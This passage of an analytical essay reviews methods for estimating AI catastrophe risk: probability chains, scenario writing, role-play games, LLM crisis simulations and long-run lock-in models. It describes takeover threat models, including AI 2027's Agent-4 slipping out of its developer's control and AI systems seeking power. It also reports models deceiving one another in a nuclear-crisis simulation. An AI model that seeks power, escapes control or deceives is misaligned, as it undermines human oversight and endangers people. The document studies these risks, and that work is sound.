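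A reader who knows nothing about the four layers might give each a 50% chance of failing and multiply these to get a risk of about 6%. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that this kind of ignorance supports a higher figure because of how the layers relate to one another. If all four always failed together, for example, the risk would be 50%. Each layer would still have a 50% chance of failing, so the estimate depends on an assumption about how the layers are linked, which the four probabilities don't include.

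### Distributions in place of single numbers

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Bates (who posts online as Froolow), reanalyses Carlsmith's chain using probability distributions. Bates wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that wanted to know the risk if human-level AI is invented, so the analysis leaves out Carlsmith's first premise and the 2070 deadline. It also adds a step to exclude cases where people deliberately order an AI to cause a catastrophe.

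Forty-two people interested in AI risk gave a probability for each of the six steps. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplied the six answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%.

A two-step chain shows why the typical result falls. If each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, well below the 25% from multiplying the two averages of 50%. One low probability is enough to make the product low, however high the other is.

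But the mean of the four products is still 25%. With independent draws, the mean of the products always equals the product of the means, so replacing each single number with a distribution that has the same mean cannot lower the overall mean. Readers raised this point in the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*. The simulations had an ordinary mean of 9.65%, close to the 9.74% Bates got by recalculating the survey averages as ordinary means and multiplying them.

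The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from the method of averaging. Bates used the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. Averaging each step this way and multiplying the averages gave a higher figure than using ordinary means, but averaging the simulated results this way gave a much lower figure than their ordinary mean, because very small probabilities pull the geometric mean of odds down strongly.

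The geometric mean of odds has some support as a way of pooling forecasts from equally good forecasters, but it is a poor guide to betting. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, fair odds correspond to 25%, whereas the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. One critic pointed out that 7.6% of Bates's simulations had a risk above 35%. If the simulations represent possible worlds, those alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk, which is more than the headline figure.

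Bates replied that the choice of average was a side issue and that funders should look at the whole distribution. A homeowner told that a house has a 10% yearly risk of fire might just buy insurance. If houses wired by one electrician have a 50% risk and all the others 1%, the homeowner should find out whether that electrician wired the house. This is a good argument for investigating which kind of world we live in, but only if the simulations correspond to kinds of world. They may instead reflect disagreement between respondents. Someone who answers 50% may think alignment has an even chance of working, or may be unsure whether it is nearly hopeless or nearly trivial, and the survey answers don't show which.

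The sampling also ignores correlations between one person's answers. A pessimist may give high probabilities at every step, but each simulation mixes that person's answers with other people's. If the hard and easy cases in the earlier example were two respondents, the average would be 8.0% with each person's answers kept together, but 5.1% with them mixed. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" to such correlations. The survey's ordinary mean of just under 10% is therefore a better summary than 1.6%, and may itself be too low.

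### Mapping the disagreements

A connected diagram can represent dependence between steps more directly than a chain can. The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) built one from a literature review and discussions with experts, extending an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main points of dispute. The new diagram covers questions such as how people might reach high-level AI, whether progress will be sudden, how AI could learn the wrong goals and which safety research might help. Because these questions are connected, one belief can affect several later ones. For instance, somebody who expects sudden progress may also expect fewer chances to correct mistakes.

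The project's software can incorporate probability estimates, and Bates hoped it would eventually supply definitive numbers. Filling in such a diagram takes many judgements. In a Bayesian network, a common type of such diagram, each box needs a probability for every combination of values of the boxes that feed into it. A yes-or-no question with five yes-or-no influences needs 32 probabilities, while each step in Carlsmith's chain needs only one.

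A successor, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, uses language models and Bayesian networks to reduce the work of modelling these arguments. Its *Preface* credits the earlier team with showing that formal modelling was possible, "even if arduously manual". Automation could make it easier to compare many authors' arguments, but the probabilities would still be guesses by those authors or by the language model.

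Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, covered a wider range of questions in less depth. They divided AI's future into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of takeoff and the strength of international governance. The dimensions had 47 possible conditions in total, which make about 15 million combinations. They collected 79 surveys that rated how likely each condition was and 42 that rated its impact. They then paired the conditions, removed inconsistent pairs and grouped similar ones to use in building scenarios.

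Respondents gave a fast takeoff the highest impact score, 88 out of 100, followed by an arms race at 86 and AI that seeks influence at 84. They rated the likelihood of a fast takeoff at only 45, and that of a single group controlling advanced AI at 38. They considered technical failure the most likely main source of danger, at 74, ahead of deliberate misuse at 62.

These scores can't be used directly as probabilities in an event tree. Respondents scored the likelihood of advanced AI arriving in under 20 years at 42, in 20 to 40 years at 66 and in more than 40 years at 43. Because they judged each condition separately, the scores add up to 151 even though the three periods are mutually exclusive. Kilian and colleagues also report correlations as high as 0.99 between dimensions, but these describe patterns in the ratings, some of which were averaged first, and don't measure how much one development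 would cause another.

More recent work adapts the probabilistic risk assessments used in nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors search an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access for hazards, then trace how each could lead to harm in society. They record likelihood and severity bands for each harm, along with the evidence for both, and software combines these into a report card. Bands suit the available evidence better than exact percentages do, and a developer can use them to make decisions about a particular system. They are less useful for a question about 2070, because assessors would have to guess which systems will exist by then.

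### Whether long chains bias the answer downward

One common objection to estimates like Carlsmith's is that they commit what Eliezer Yudkowsky has called the "multiple stage fallacy". People may fail to update on earlier steps, as in the example above, and they are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. If an event is certain, but an analyst splits it into six steps and a cautious forecaster gives each one 90%, the product is only 53%. Splitting the argument into more steps would lower the estimate further, even though the event is still certain.

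Carlsmith takes the objection seriously but replies that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. As a partial check, he reduced the chain to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He also rewrote both versions as arguments that humanity will be fine, and each gave about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He doubts that these checks remove much bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Bates merged some steps to leave four uncertain parameters. This made very low results rarer but hardly changed the geometric mean of odds.

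A model that combines independent routes to catastrophe is biased toward high estimates instead. If an analyst lists six such routes and a cautious forecaster refuses to go below 10% for any of them, the total is at least 47%, even if every route is impossible. A critic in the forum discussion argued that both kinds of model are biased by their structure, and suggested building several models with different structures and taking a weighted average of their results.

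A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith agrees that his premises give a lower bound, because researchers might build dangerous AI out of curiosity even without strong incentives, or less capable systems might seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate also excludes catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power, including those in which AI gives the wrong people too much power. If these other routes had an independent 10% chance, the total would rise from 5% to about 15%. Chains can also omit routes to safety, and an estimate can fall by about a third when the model lets researchers solve alignment either before or after dangerous AI appears, instead of fixing the order.

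Bates replied that people who believe in many routes to catastrophe should publish a model with probabilities. A search of two online forums had found only Carlsmith's model and ten reviews that put new numbers into it. The lack of alternatives is a fair complaint about the literature, but it isn't evidence that Carlsmith's structure is right. Barrett and Baum's tree could be a starting point because it already has several routes under its OR gates, but someone would have to supply the probabilities and settle the uncertain gates.

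## Writing scenarios and playing them out

An analyst who builds an event tree decides in advance which events matter and what can follow each of them. Real governments and companies misread each other, change leaders and make hurried decisions, all of which is hard to capture in equations. Military and business planners have long used two looser methods. In a scenario, authors work out a possible course of events in prose. In a role-play, people act as companies and governments and react to one another's moves.

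Neither writing scenarios nor playing them out produces a probability. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* presents scenarios as a complement to forecasting. Nobody can reliably predict how AI will develop, so planners should check how a strategy would perform in several plausible futures.

### Choosing scenarios from a grid

Morphological analysis is a way of deciding which futures to write about. The analyst lists the main drivers of change and the values each could take, then forms every combination. The analyst then removes those that don't make sense and picks a few that contrast strongly. Each yes-or-no driver doubles the number of combinations, so three drivers give 8, nine give 512, and 25 give more than 33 million.

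The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used this method for *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios with two endings each, published in July 2025. The think tank started with 25 drivers and kept nine. It dropped drivers that matter mainly through their effect on others, such as a public backlash, which would make an international agreement more likely. It also dropped drivers that mostly follow from others, such as job losses.

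Each of the nine is a yes-or-no question with a definition. For example, "automated AI R&D" means that AI agents could speed up the whole research process at least threefold. An arms race means that the US and Chinese governments have both launched big projects to outpace each other, such as investments of over $10 billion. An agreement must restrict AI development and bind at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, China and the EU.

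The table applies the method to just these three drivers. The Centre ruled out an arms race without automated research, reasoning that AI would then be unlikely to become a national security priority. That removes two of the eight combinations.

| Automated AI research | US–China arms race | Binding agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Kept, and chosen as "progress levels off" |
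| No | No | Yes | Kept |
| No | Yes | No | Removed |
| No | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| Yes | No | No | Kept |
| Yes | No | Yes | Kept, and chosen as "diplomacy" |
| Yes | Yes | No | Kept, and chosen as "race" |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |

The three chosen cases contrast well because any two of them differ on two drivers. A rule that excludes one pair of values removes a quarter of all combinations, however many other drivers there are. The Centre could therefore check pairs and triplets instead of reading 512 futures. It lists four such rules, which together leave 210 combinations.

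One of the rules lists the wrong combination for removal. The Centre says it left out futures in which people can freely download powerful AI models but nobody misuses them on a large scale. But the combination it lists is powerful open models with inadequate guardrails, which is the case it wanted to keep. The Centre says it left out the harmless version because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because harmless open models are unlikely. The surviving combinations were therefore selected for usefulness, and their number doesn't indicate how likely any kind of future is.

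The Centre then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, wrote a year-by-year draft of each and asked 20 experts from outside the AI industry for comments. In the first draft, an arms race led to open conflict. Some reviewers thought a long, tense standoff was also plausible, so the final version includes both endings.

The scenario "Plateau" has two endings, which depend on whether a leading company's bet on a huge training run in 2027 succeeds. In one, the run disappoints and investors pull out, but cheap, modest AI tools spread anyway. In the other, the run succeeds and a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. Within months, outsiders remove that model's safeguards and start a wave of automated hacking.

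The Centre chose not to say how likely each scenario is, because it wanted policymakers to consider all of them. This leaves readers without guidance on when to drop one. In "Plateau", progress has flattened by late 2026, but METR's time horizons show no slowdown. Anyone who still tests policies against all five scenarios gives "Plateau" as much attention as the others.

GO-Science, the British government's science office, used a similar method for *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026. It combined six uncertainties into five scenarios and left out any response by the UK government, so that officials could add their own policies and see what changed. GO-Science expects the real future to contain elements of each scenario. Because the scenarios overlap, they can't serve as the branches of an event tree, whose probabilities have to add up to 100%.

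### Following a single path

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described one future in detail and tried to make it accurate. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then worked out what would follow, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

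The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals start out three to nine months behind. By 2027 OpenBrain's AI system, Agent-4, makes the company's research 50 times as fast, but the company can't tell whether it has the intended goals. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using it, but a Chinese competitor is two months behind, so shutting the system down would mean giving up the lead.

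The authors first wrote the ending they considered more likely, in which the race continues and everyone dies. They then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point, in which the company slows down. *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* compares this second ending to a "hail mary pass" because it shows that survival is possible without offering a strategy for achieving it.

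A story written by choosing the likeliest next step each time leaves out surprises. Suppose it covers ten periods, each with a 20% chance of a major disruption such as a war or a chip shortage. In every period, the likeliest outcome is no disruption, so the story contains none, even though the chance of at least one is 89%. Most disruptions would slow AI down, so a story written this way tends to reach its milestones early. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

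### Describing a recommended course

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, a scenario describing what the group thinks governments should do. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and China delay it until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, explains its rule that the United States makes only good choices, while every other country pursues its own interests and cheats when it would benefit.

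The plan depends on an agreement that doesn't require the two countries to trust each other. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones through customer records, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. This would cover an estimated 98.5% of chips. The countries then limit how capable AI can become, and raise that limit together until the mid-2030s, when they stop at about the level of the best human experts. Humans keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work out how to make more powerful AI safe. Around 2040, once they are very confident in the results, they give AI the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

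While working through the details, the team found reasons not to wait much longer than that. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade, and arms control treaties tend to collapse eventually. In the discussion under *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, a team member put the chance that a secret project would reach expert-level AI undetected before 2040 at about 10%. The chance that the agreement in the team's preferred plan would dissolve or seriously weaken by then was about 50%, even if the United States did everything right.

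That is still more optimistic than Gan's limit of about 19 months for a negotiated pause, partly because Plan A puts the supply of new chips under joint control instead of letting both countries keep adding them.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve the plan, objected that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. In the story, for example, every American receives a dividend that grows from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. That could be a recommendation, a forecast or a hope. A supplement to the plan sorts the story's elements into aspirational and realistic ones. This helps, but most people who hear about the plan won't read the supplement.

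The three projects serve different purposes, and each leaves a different question open.

| | The Centre's five scenarios | *AI 2027* | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the authors decide what happens | They combine drivers and choose contrasting cases | They take what seems the likeliest next step | The US chooses well and others follow their interests |
| Main use | Testing whether a policy works in different futures | Making a forecast specific enough for others to check | Finding out what a good outcome would require |
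| What remains open | How likely each scenario is | What happens if an early step goes differently | Whether the US would make those choices |

### Role-playing a race

When one author writes every character's moves, the scenario includes only moves that author thought of. In a role-play, each player looks for moves that help their own side and may find some the designer hadn't considered. The AI Futures Project runs its exercises partly for this reason.

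The best-documented game of this kind is Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all. Most had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies.

A turn represents two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything from a treaty proposal to a cyberattack, and divides its research effort among the projects on a chart of future technologies. Teams commit to their choices before seeing each other's, and can keep actions secret even after that. A facilitator decides what happens, taking account of each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength. US elections take place every second turn and depend partly on a dice roll.

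The top of the chart is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each team that deploys such a system rolls dice to determine whether it is safe, and one unsafe system prevents a good ending. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending falls from 70% with one system to 34% with three.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues identified twelve recurring patterns. Among them:

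- Companies stress safety when talking to governments but often neglect it in their own research.
- Several teams often reach the most advanced AI at the same time, on the last turn.
- American companies tend to side with the US government and Chinese companies with China's, and in quite a few games the bloc that is behind attacks the leader.
- Few games include an agreement to slow down. When one does, the facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply, and usually at least one cheats.
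- Government policy mostly reacts to problems that have already appeared.

They also report that no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that option in almost every game. This is striking because many players worked on AI risk or were training to. But nothing real was at stake, and a team that waits on the last turn may have no later turn in which to benefit from waiting. Some groups agreed to pause earlier in the game, and those games often ended better.

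It is hard to tell which patterns come from the players and which from the rules. For example, the danger of having several advanced systems follows directly from the separate dice rolls. The three facilitators helped to design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the study. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they describe most of their findings with words like "often" and "usually", without counts.

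The players were also mostly young, educated people from Europe and North America, so Gruetzemacher and colleagues' finding that China acts more consistently than the US to reduce catastrophic risk reflects how these people imagine China. The researchers accept most of these limits and add that the game leaves out start-ups, which in reality developed many of the leading systems. The game is mainly for teaching, so it may not need to be an accurate model. As evidence about what governments would do, it is more useful for suggesting possibilities than for estimating how often they would happen.

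### Using language models as players

Language models can play thousands of games, while human role-plays are slow and expensive. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes two earlier systems. WarAgent used language models to replay the two world wars, and Rivera and colleagues had models act as countries in invented crises and scored how far they escalated. Payne (2026) had leading models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis, and the models deceived each other by signalling one thing and doing another.

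A language model can play with some sophistication without playing as a person would. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, with teams simulated by language models in a fictional US–China crisis. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the choices of the models, which are now old.

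Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, tested six newer models on four exercises that instructors had designed for American MBA students. Three exercises were about international tensions, such as the US–China dispute over Taiwan, and the fourth was about a wildfire. Students and models read the same briefings and chose from the same lists of actions. The table shows how often each model made the same choice as the students.

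| Model | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would match the students' between 17% and 33% of the time. By the second round, the models matched them about that often. Solopova and colleagues suggest that the early agreement came from shared rules of thumb, which stop helping as a crisis develops. Only one group of students played each role, so we don't know how often two groups would have agreed with each other. In the second round, they might have disagreed as much as the models and the students did. MBA students may also choose differently from officials.

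*Humans Are More Diverse* also checks whether models understand the game. Its two-company game is a version of Han and colleagues' race, in which unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development and earns more in each round. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. The company ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, which the two share if they tie. The winner then risks losing everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

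The table shows what a company can expect from a nine-round race against a rival that is always safe.

| Company's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A single unsafe round is very profitable even at the highest risk, because it breaks the tie and wins the whole prize. The gain would be smaller if the rival retaliated. To play well, a company therefore has to track who is ahead, how much risk it has accumulated and how its rival responds.

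The models often recalled the rules but were worse at tracking the state of the race and calculating expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic could change their later choices, and so could presenting the same game in a different form. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play also responded differently to risk and to their rivals' moves. None of these patterns would be visible in a simulation's results if they included only how often the players raced.

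The theory doesn't describe people perfectly either. An evolutionary model of the game predicts more restraint at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but an earlier experiment with human players found no clear difference between the two.

On this evidence, running a simulation thousands of times gives a precise estimate of what particular models do with particular instructions, but a poor estimate of what governments would do. It may still reveal strategies that a designer has overlooked. The models' behavior would matter more if officials came to rely on AI for advice in a crisis, because a realistic simulation would need to include an AI adviser.

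### Whether detail misleads or exposes errors

Vivid detail can make a story seem more likely than it is. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic, the tendency to rate events as more likely when they are easier to imagine. If a scenario contains 20 events and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 12% chance. Adding a detail can't raise that figure, but it makes the story easier to picture. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges that its own authors are vulnerable to this bias.

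The bias is the opposite of the one critics see in Carlsmith's chain of premises, because people who read the steps as a story may never multiply the probabilities.

Brookings (2020) warns that people who rely on one scenario are more likely to anchor on it, treating a first estimate as the basis for all later ones. Readers also can't tell from a story how confident its authors are in each part. As the AI Futures Project points out, it would be awkward to write that the US nationalises AI "with 38% probability". The detail in a scenario doesn't always reach the people it might help. Axios' *First look* (2026), for example, summarised the advice in Plan A as "slow everything down".

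The AI Futures Project replies that writing a proposal in detail can expose mistakes that a vague version would hide. While writing Plan A, the group wanted the US and China to agree to a pause before AI could replace the best programmers. They then noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet, so they added a crash programme to develop it. This also changed what they recommend people work on now.

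The AI Futures Project applies the same test to other people's proposals. Retraining displaced office workers looks less sensible once somebody asks which jobs they would move into and how soon AI could do those too. Making AI companies legally liable for damage might prevent some risky releases, but it wouldn't do much for OpenBrain when it must choose between losing control of Agent-4 and losing to China. The AI Futures Project accepts that someone who worries more about criminals misusing AI could write a different story in which liability matters a great deal, but the two sides would then know which future they disagreed about.

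The reply works better for plans than for forecasts. If a plan fails in a plausible story, it has a weakness, even if that story is unlikely. But a forecast can be entirely consistent and still be improbable. Detail also exposes errors only on the path the story follows. One reader of Plan A pointed out that it never considers the US government taking over the AI companies, although the government would have strong political motives and legal powers to do so. A grid of drivers is better at catching such omissions, but only if someone has included government ownership as a driver.

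The AI Futures Project also tests whether everyone in the story is doing what best serves their interests. Another reader objected that political leaders sometimes act out of pride or anger, and that a public insult could change US policy even if nobody's interests had changed. Role-play has an advantage here because a player who has just been insulted may retaliate even when it doesn't serve their interests.

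## Modelling outcomes that last

Written scenarios usually stop soon after superintelligence arrives, when people have either died or settled on some way of living with it. It is harder to predict how long such an arrangement would last, because there is no past case to extrapolate from. Modellers can take some firm limits from physics, but much of the rest depends on rates that nobody has measured.

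### Physical limits

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists limits that apply to any computer, no matter how clever its designer is. No signal can travel faster than light. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, and Bremermann's limit caps how fast a given mass can compute.

These ceilings are so high that they don't help anyone forecast this century. At room temperature, Landauer's minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. If each of the roughly 10²⁴ operations in a person's lifetime of learning erases a thousand bits, the minimum energy for that lifetime is about 0.8 kilowatt-hours. Bremermann's limit is about 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram, enough for each kilogram to run 10²³ such lifetimes every second.

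Other limits in the report may matter much sooner. An experiment on a living organism or an economy takes as long as the organism or economy takes to respond, unless somebody can simulate it precisely enough. Building things takes time and energy, and measurements are never exact. Some problems also get harder faster than computing power grows. If each extra step of a plan multiplies the possibilities by ten, a tenfold increase in computing power lets brute-force search look just one step further ahead. Effective compute is growing about tenfold a year, so such a search would gain about one step a year. Practical systems do much better because they learn which possibilities to ignore.

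The report acknowledges that its list doesn't easily show whether superintelligence could do any particular thing, such as cure ageing. The list rules out an all-powerful AI, but few forecasters expected one.

### AIXI, an upper bound on intelligence

A different kind of ceiling comes from mathematics. AIXI, devised by Marcus Hutter, one of the report's authors, is an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power. It acts in an unknown environment, which returns observations and rewards, and it works as follows:

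1. It treats every environment that a computer program could simulate as a possibility. Each gets a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
2. After each observation, it raises the weights of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the others, using Bayes' rule.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the environments by weight.

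Suppose two programs, 5 and 8 bits long, could explain what AIXI has seen. The shorter one starts with eight times the weight of the longer one. If the next observations are 16 times as likely under the longer program, it ends up with twice the weight of the shorter one. Solomonoff worked out this preference for short programs two decades before his growth model.

Hutter and Shane Legg used the same weights to define a score for any agent π:

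Score(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ))·V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in each. AIXI has the highest possible score on this weighted average by construction, but a specialised system can still beat it on a particular task.

Nobody can build AIXI, because finding the shortest program for every environment would require knowing which programs ever finish running, and no algorithm can determine that in general. Researchers have designed approximations that improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it to keep improving steadily. AIXI also can't represent a world that contains itself, because it considers only computable environments and isn't computable. A 2025 extension is meant to fix this by letting such agents reason about themselves and one another.

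Even the weights are partly arbitrary, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. If translating between two languages takes a 100-bit program, switching languages can change a starting weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The choice of language would stop mattering with unlimited observations, which no real system has.

The theory makes it plausible that intelligence could go far beyond the human level, but it doesn't show how far engineers could ever take it. Genewein and colleagues say they don't apply the score literally. Their informal threshold for superintelligence is a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, a much higher bar than the AI Futures Project's. The theory also takes the reward as given, so it can't help predict what a superintelligence would use its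 abilities for.

### What could keep one order in place

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, describes the kind of order that might last longest. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that stays almost invisible, or a moral code that everybody has reason to enforce.

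Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from small bands into states and international bodies. He wrote that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and similar technologies let it stop every internal challenge. Some of that stability comes from the definition, which requires a singleton to be able to prevent all threats, so an order that a rival overthrows doesn't qualify. It is uncertain whether any order could meet that definition for long.

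Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values without error, and to run institutions that competently pursue those values for millions of years, plausibly trillions. Human institutions struggle with both tasks because founders die and their successors reinterpret the rules. An AI system could keep running indefinitely, and its owners could copy it exactly, including its memories.

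Copying a record makes it much more likely to last. Suppose a record of an institution's aims has a 1% chance of being corrupted each year. A single copy has a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand years. If the institution keeps ten copies that fail independently and repairs the damaged ones every year, it will lose all ten in the same year about once in 10²⁰ years.

But the copies may not fail independently. A war, a revolt or a flaw in the repair software could ruin all ten at once. If the chance of such an event is one in ten thousand each year, the institution lasts about 10,000 years on average, however many copies it makes. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it has to keep the total yearly risk below about one in 1.4 million. Recorded history covers only a few thousand years, so it can't show that any institution is that safe.

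Finnveden and colleagues claim only that lock-in would be feasible, which is easier to defend than claiming that it will happen. Before their report came out, Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his argument about this century's importance. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it.

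### Competition and drift

Without a singleton, competition can change a civilisation even if nobody wants it to. If one group puts everything into expansion and grows by 5% a year, while everyone else spends some of their resources on living well and grows by 4%, the first group's share of all resources rises from 1% to half in 480 years. If both growth rates are six times as high, this takes 97 years. Bostrom saw no firm reason to expect such selection to favour anything people value. He pointed to Hanson's model of space colonisation, in which competing settlers burn up shared resources in a race outward unless a singleton prevents it.

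A singleton could stop this by changing the incentives. In the example, a tax that cut the first group's growth to 4% would freeze the shares where they were. But competition also helps get rid of bad governments, because a state with ruinous policies loses people and influence to its neighbours, and its citizens can see that life is better elsewhere. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so the features that keep it stable would also make its mistakes permanent.

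Changes in values can also work against selection. If 1% of the expanding group's resources passed each year to people who preferred the slower life, the group's advantage would disappear. The evolutionary argument therefore holds only if values pass reliably from one generation to the next. Human values often don't, but copied software could pass values on reliably, which would strengthen both selection and lock-in.

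### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could permanently lose control even if no AI ever tried to seize it. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy. Governments also need people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and this need gives some protection even to people who can't vote. A government that relies on AI for all three can ignore its citizens and still function. States that live on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

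Competition pushes companies and states to replace people with AI. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps human officials and soldiers risks falling behind its rivals. People also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, so the replacement happens sooner.

In the milder version of this future, people stay comfortable but have less and less influence, much as workers in Restrepo's model keep their wages while their share of income shrinks. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people no longer need wages, but they rely on payments from a state that no longer needs their work or taxes.

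Tom Davidson disputes how far this would go in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025). He argues that if AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, so the likely result is extreme inequality among people rather than the disempowerment of everyone. He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would compete themselves out of power while truthful AI advisers warned them about it. He guesses that universal disempowerment with well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

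But legal owners don't always control what they own. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how to spend it. This example supports Kulveit and colleagues less than it seems to, because English kings gave up much of their power after a civil war and a revolution, not through a quiet drift. Davidson does accept one of their main points, which is that cultures used to die out if they left their members unable to work or feed themselves, and that this check disappears once AI does the work.

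In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks gradual accounts leave out open conflict. He objects that their feedback loops only ever make things worse, although people who feel threatened organise and resist. They might do so before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. The path could then branch or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect AI-assisted surveillance and policing to weaken it.

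A minimal model, invented here, shows what the two sides disagree about. Let x be the influence people have lost in the economy and y the influence they have lost in politics:

dx/dt = b·y − a·x

dy/dt = b·x − a·y

The parameter b is how strongly a loss in one area causes losses in the other, and a is how quickly people win back lost influence. Adding the equations shows that the total loss, x + y, grows at the rate b − a. If b is 6% a year and a is 4%, the loss doubles every 35 years. If a is 8% instead, it halves every 35 years. To judge whether the gradual account is right, somebody would therefore have to estimate both rates, not just point out that people resist or list feedback loops. Kulveit and colleagues suggest quantities that could help, including AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

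### Four classes of long-run trajectory

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, sort possible futures over the whole period in which civilisation could exist. They use four classes:

- Status quo: civilisation stays broadly as it is now.
- Catastrophe: one or more events do it serious harm.
- Technological transformation: radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course.
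- Astronomical: it expands beyond Earth.

They consider the status quo unlikely to last, since the Earth itself won't stay the same. Present trends would also end it if they continued. An economy that grows by 2% a year is 400 million times as large after a thousand years, and it is hard to imagine it still looking familiar.

The classes overlap, because a breakthrough could lead to a catastrophe or to settlements in space. Like GO-Science's scenarios, they therefore can't serve as the branches of an event tree.

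Baum and colleagues draw the trajectories as curves but deliberately leave the vertical axis unlabelled. It could show population, output or quality of life, though any of these could lose its meaning over a million years. The choice depends partly on ethics, and it matters a great deal for AI. Baum and colleagues count a civilisation run by machines as "human" if people or their descendants built the machines. A future in which AI runs a booming economy and people have no say would rise steeply on a graph of output and fall to zero on a graph of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues would call that future an existential catastrophe.

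### A world with two lasting states

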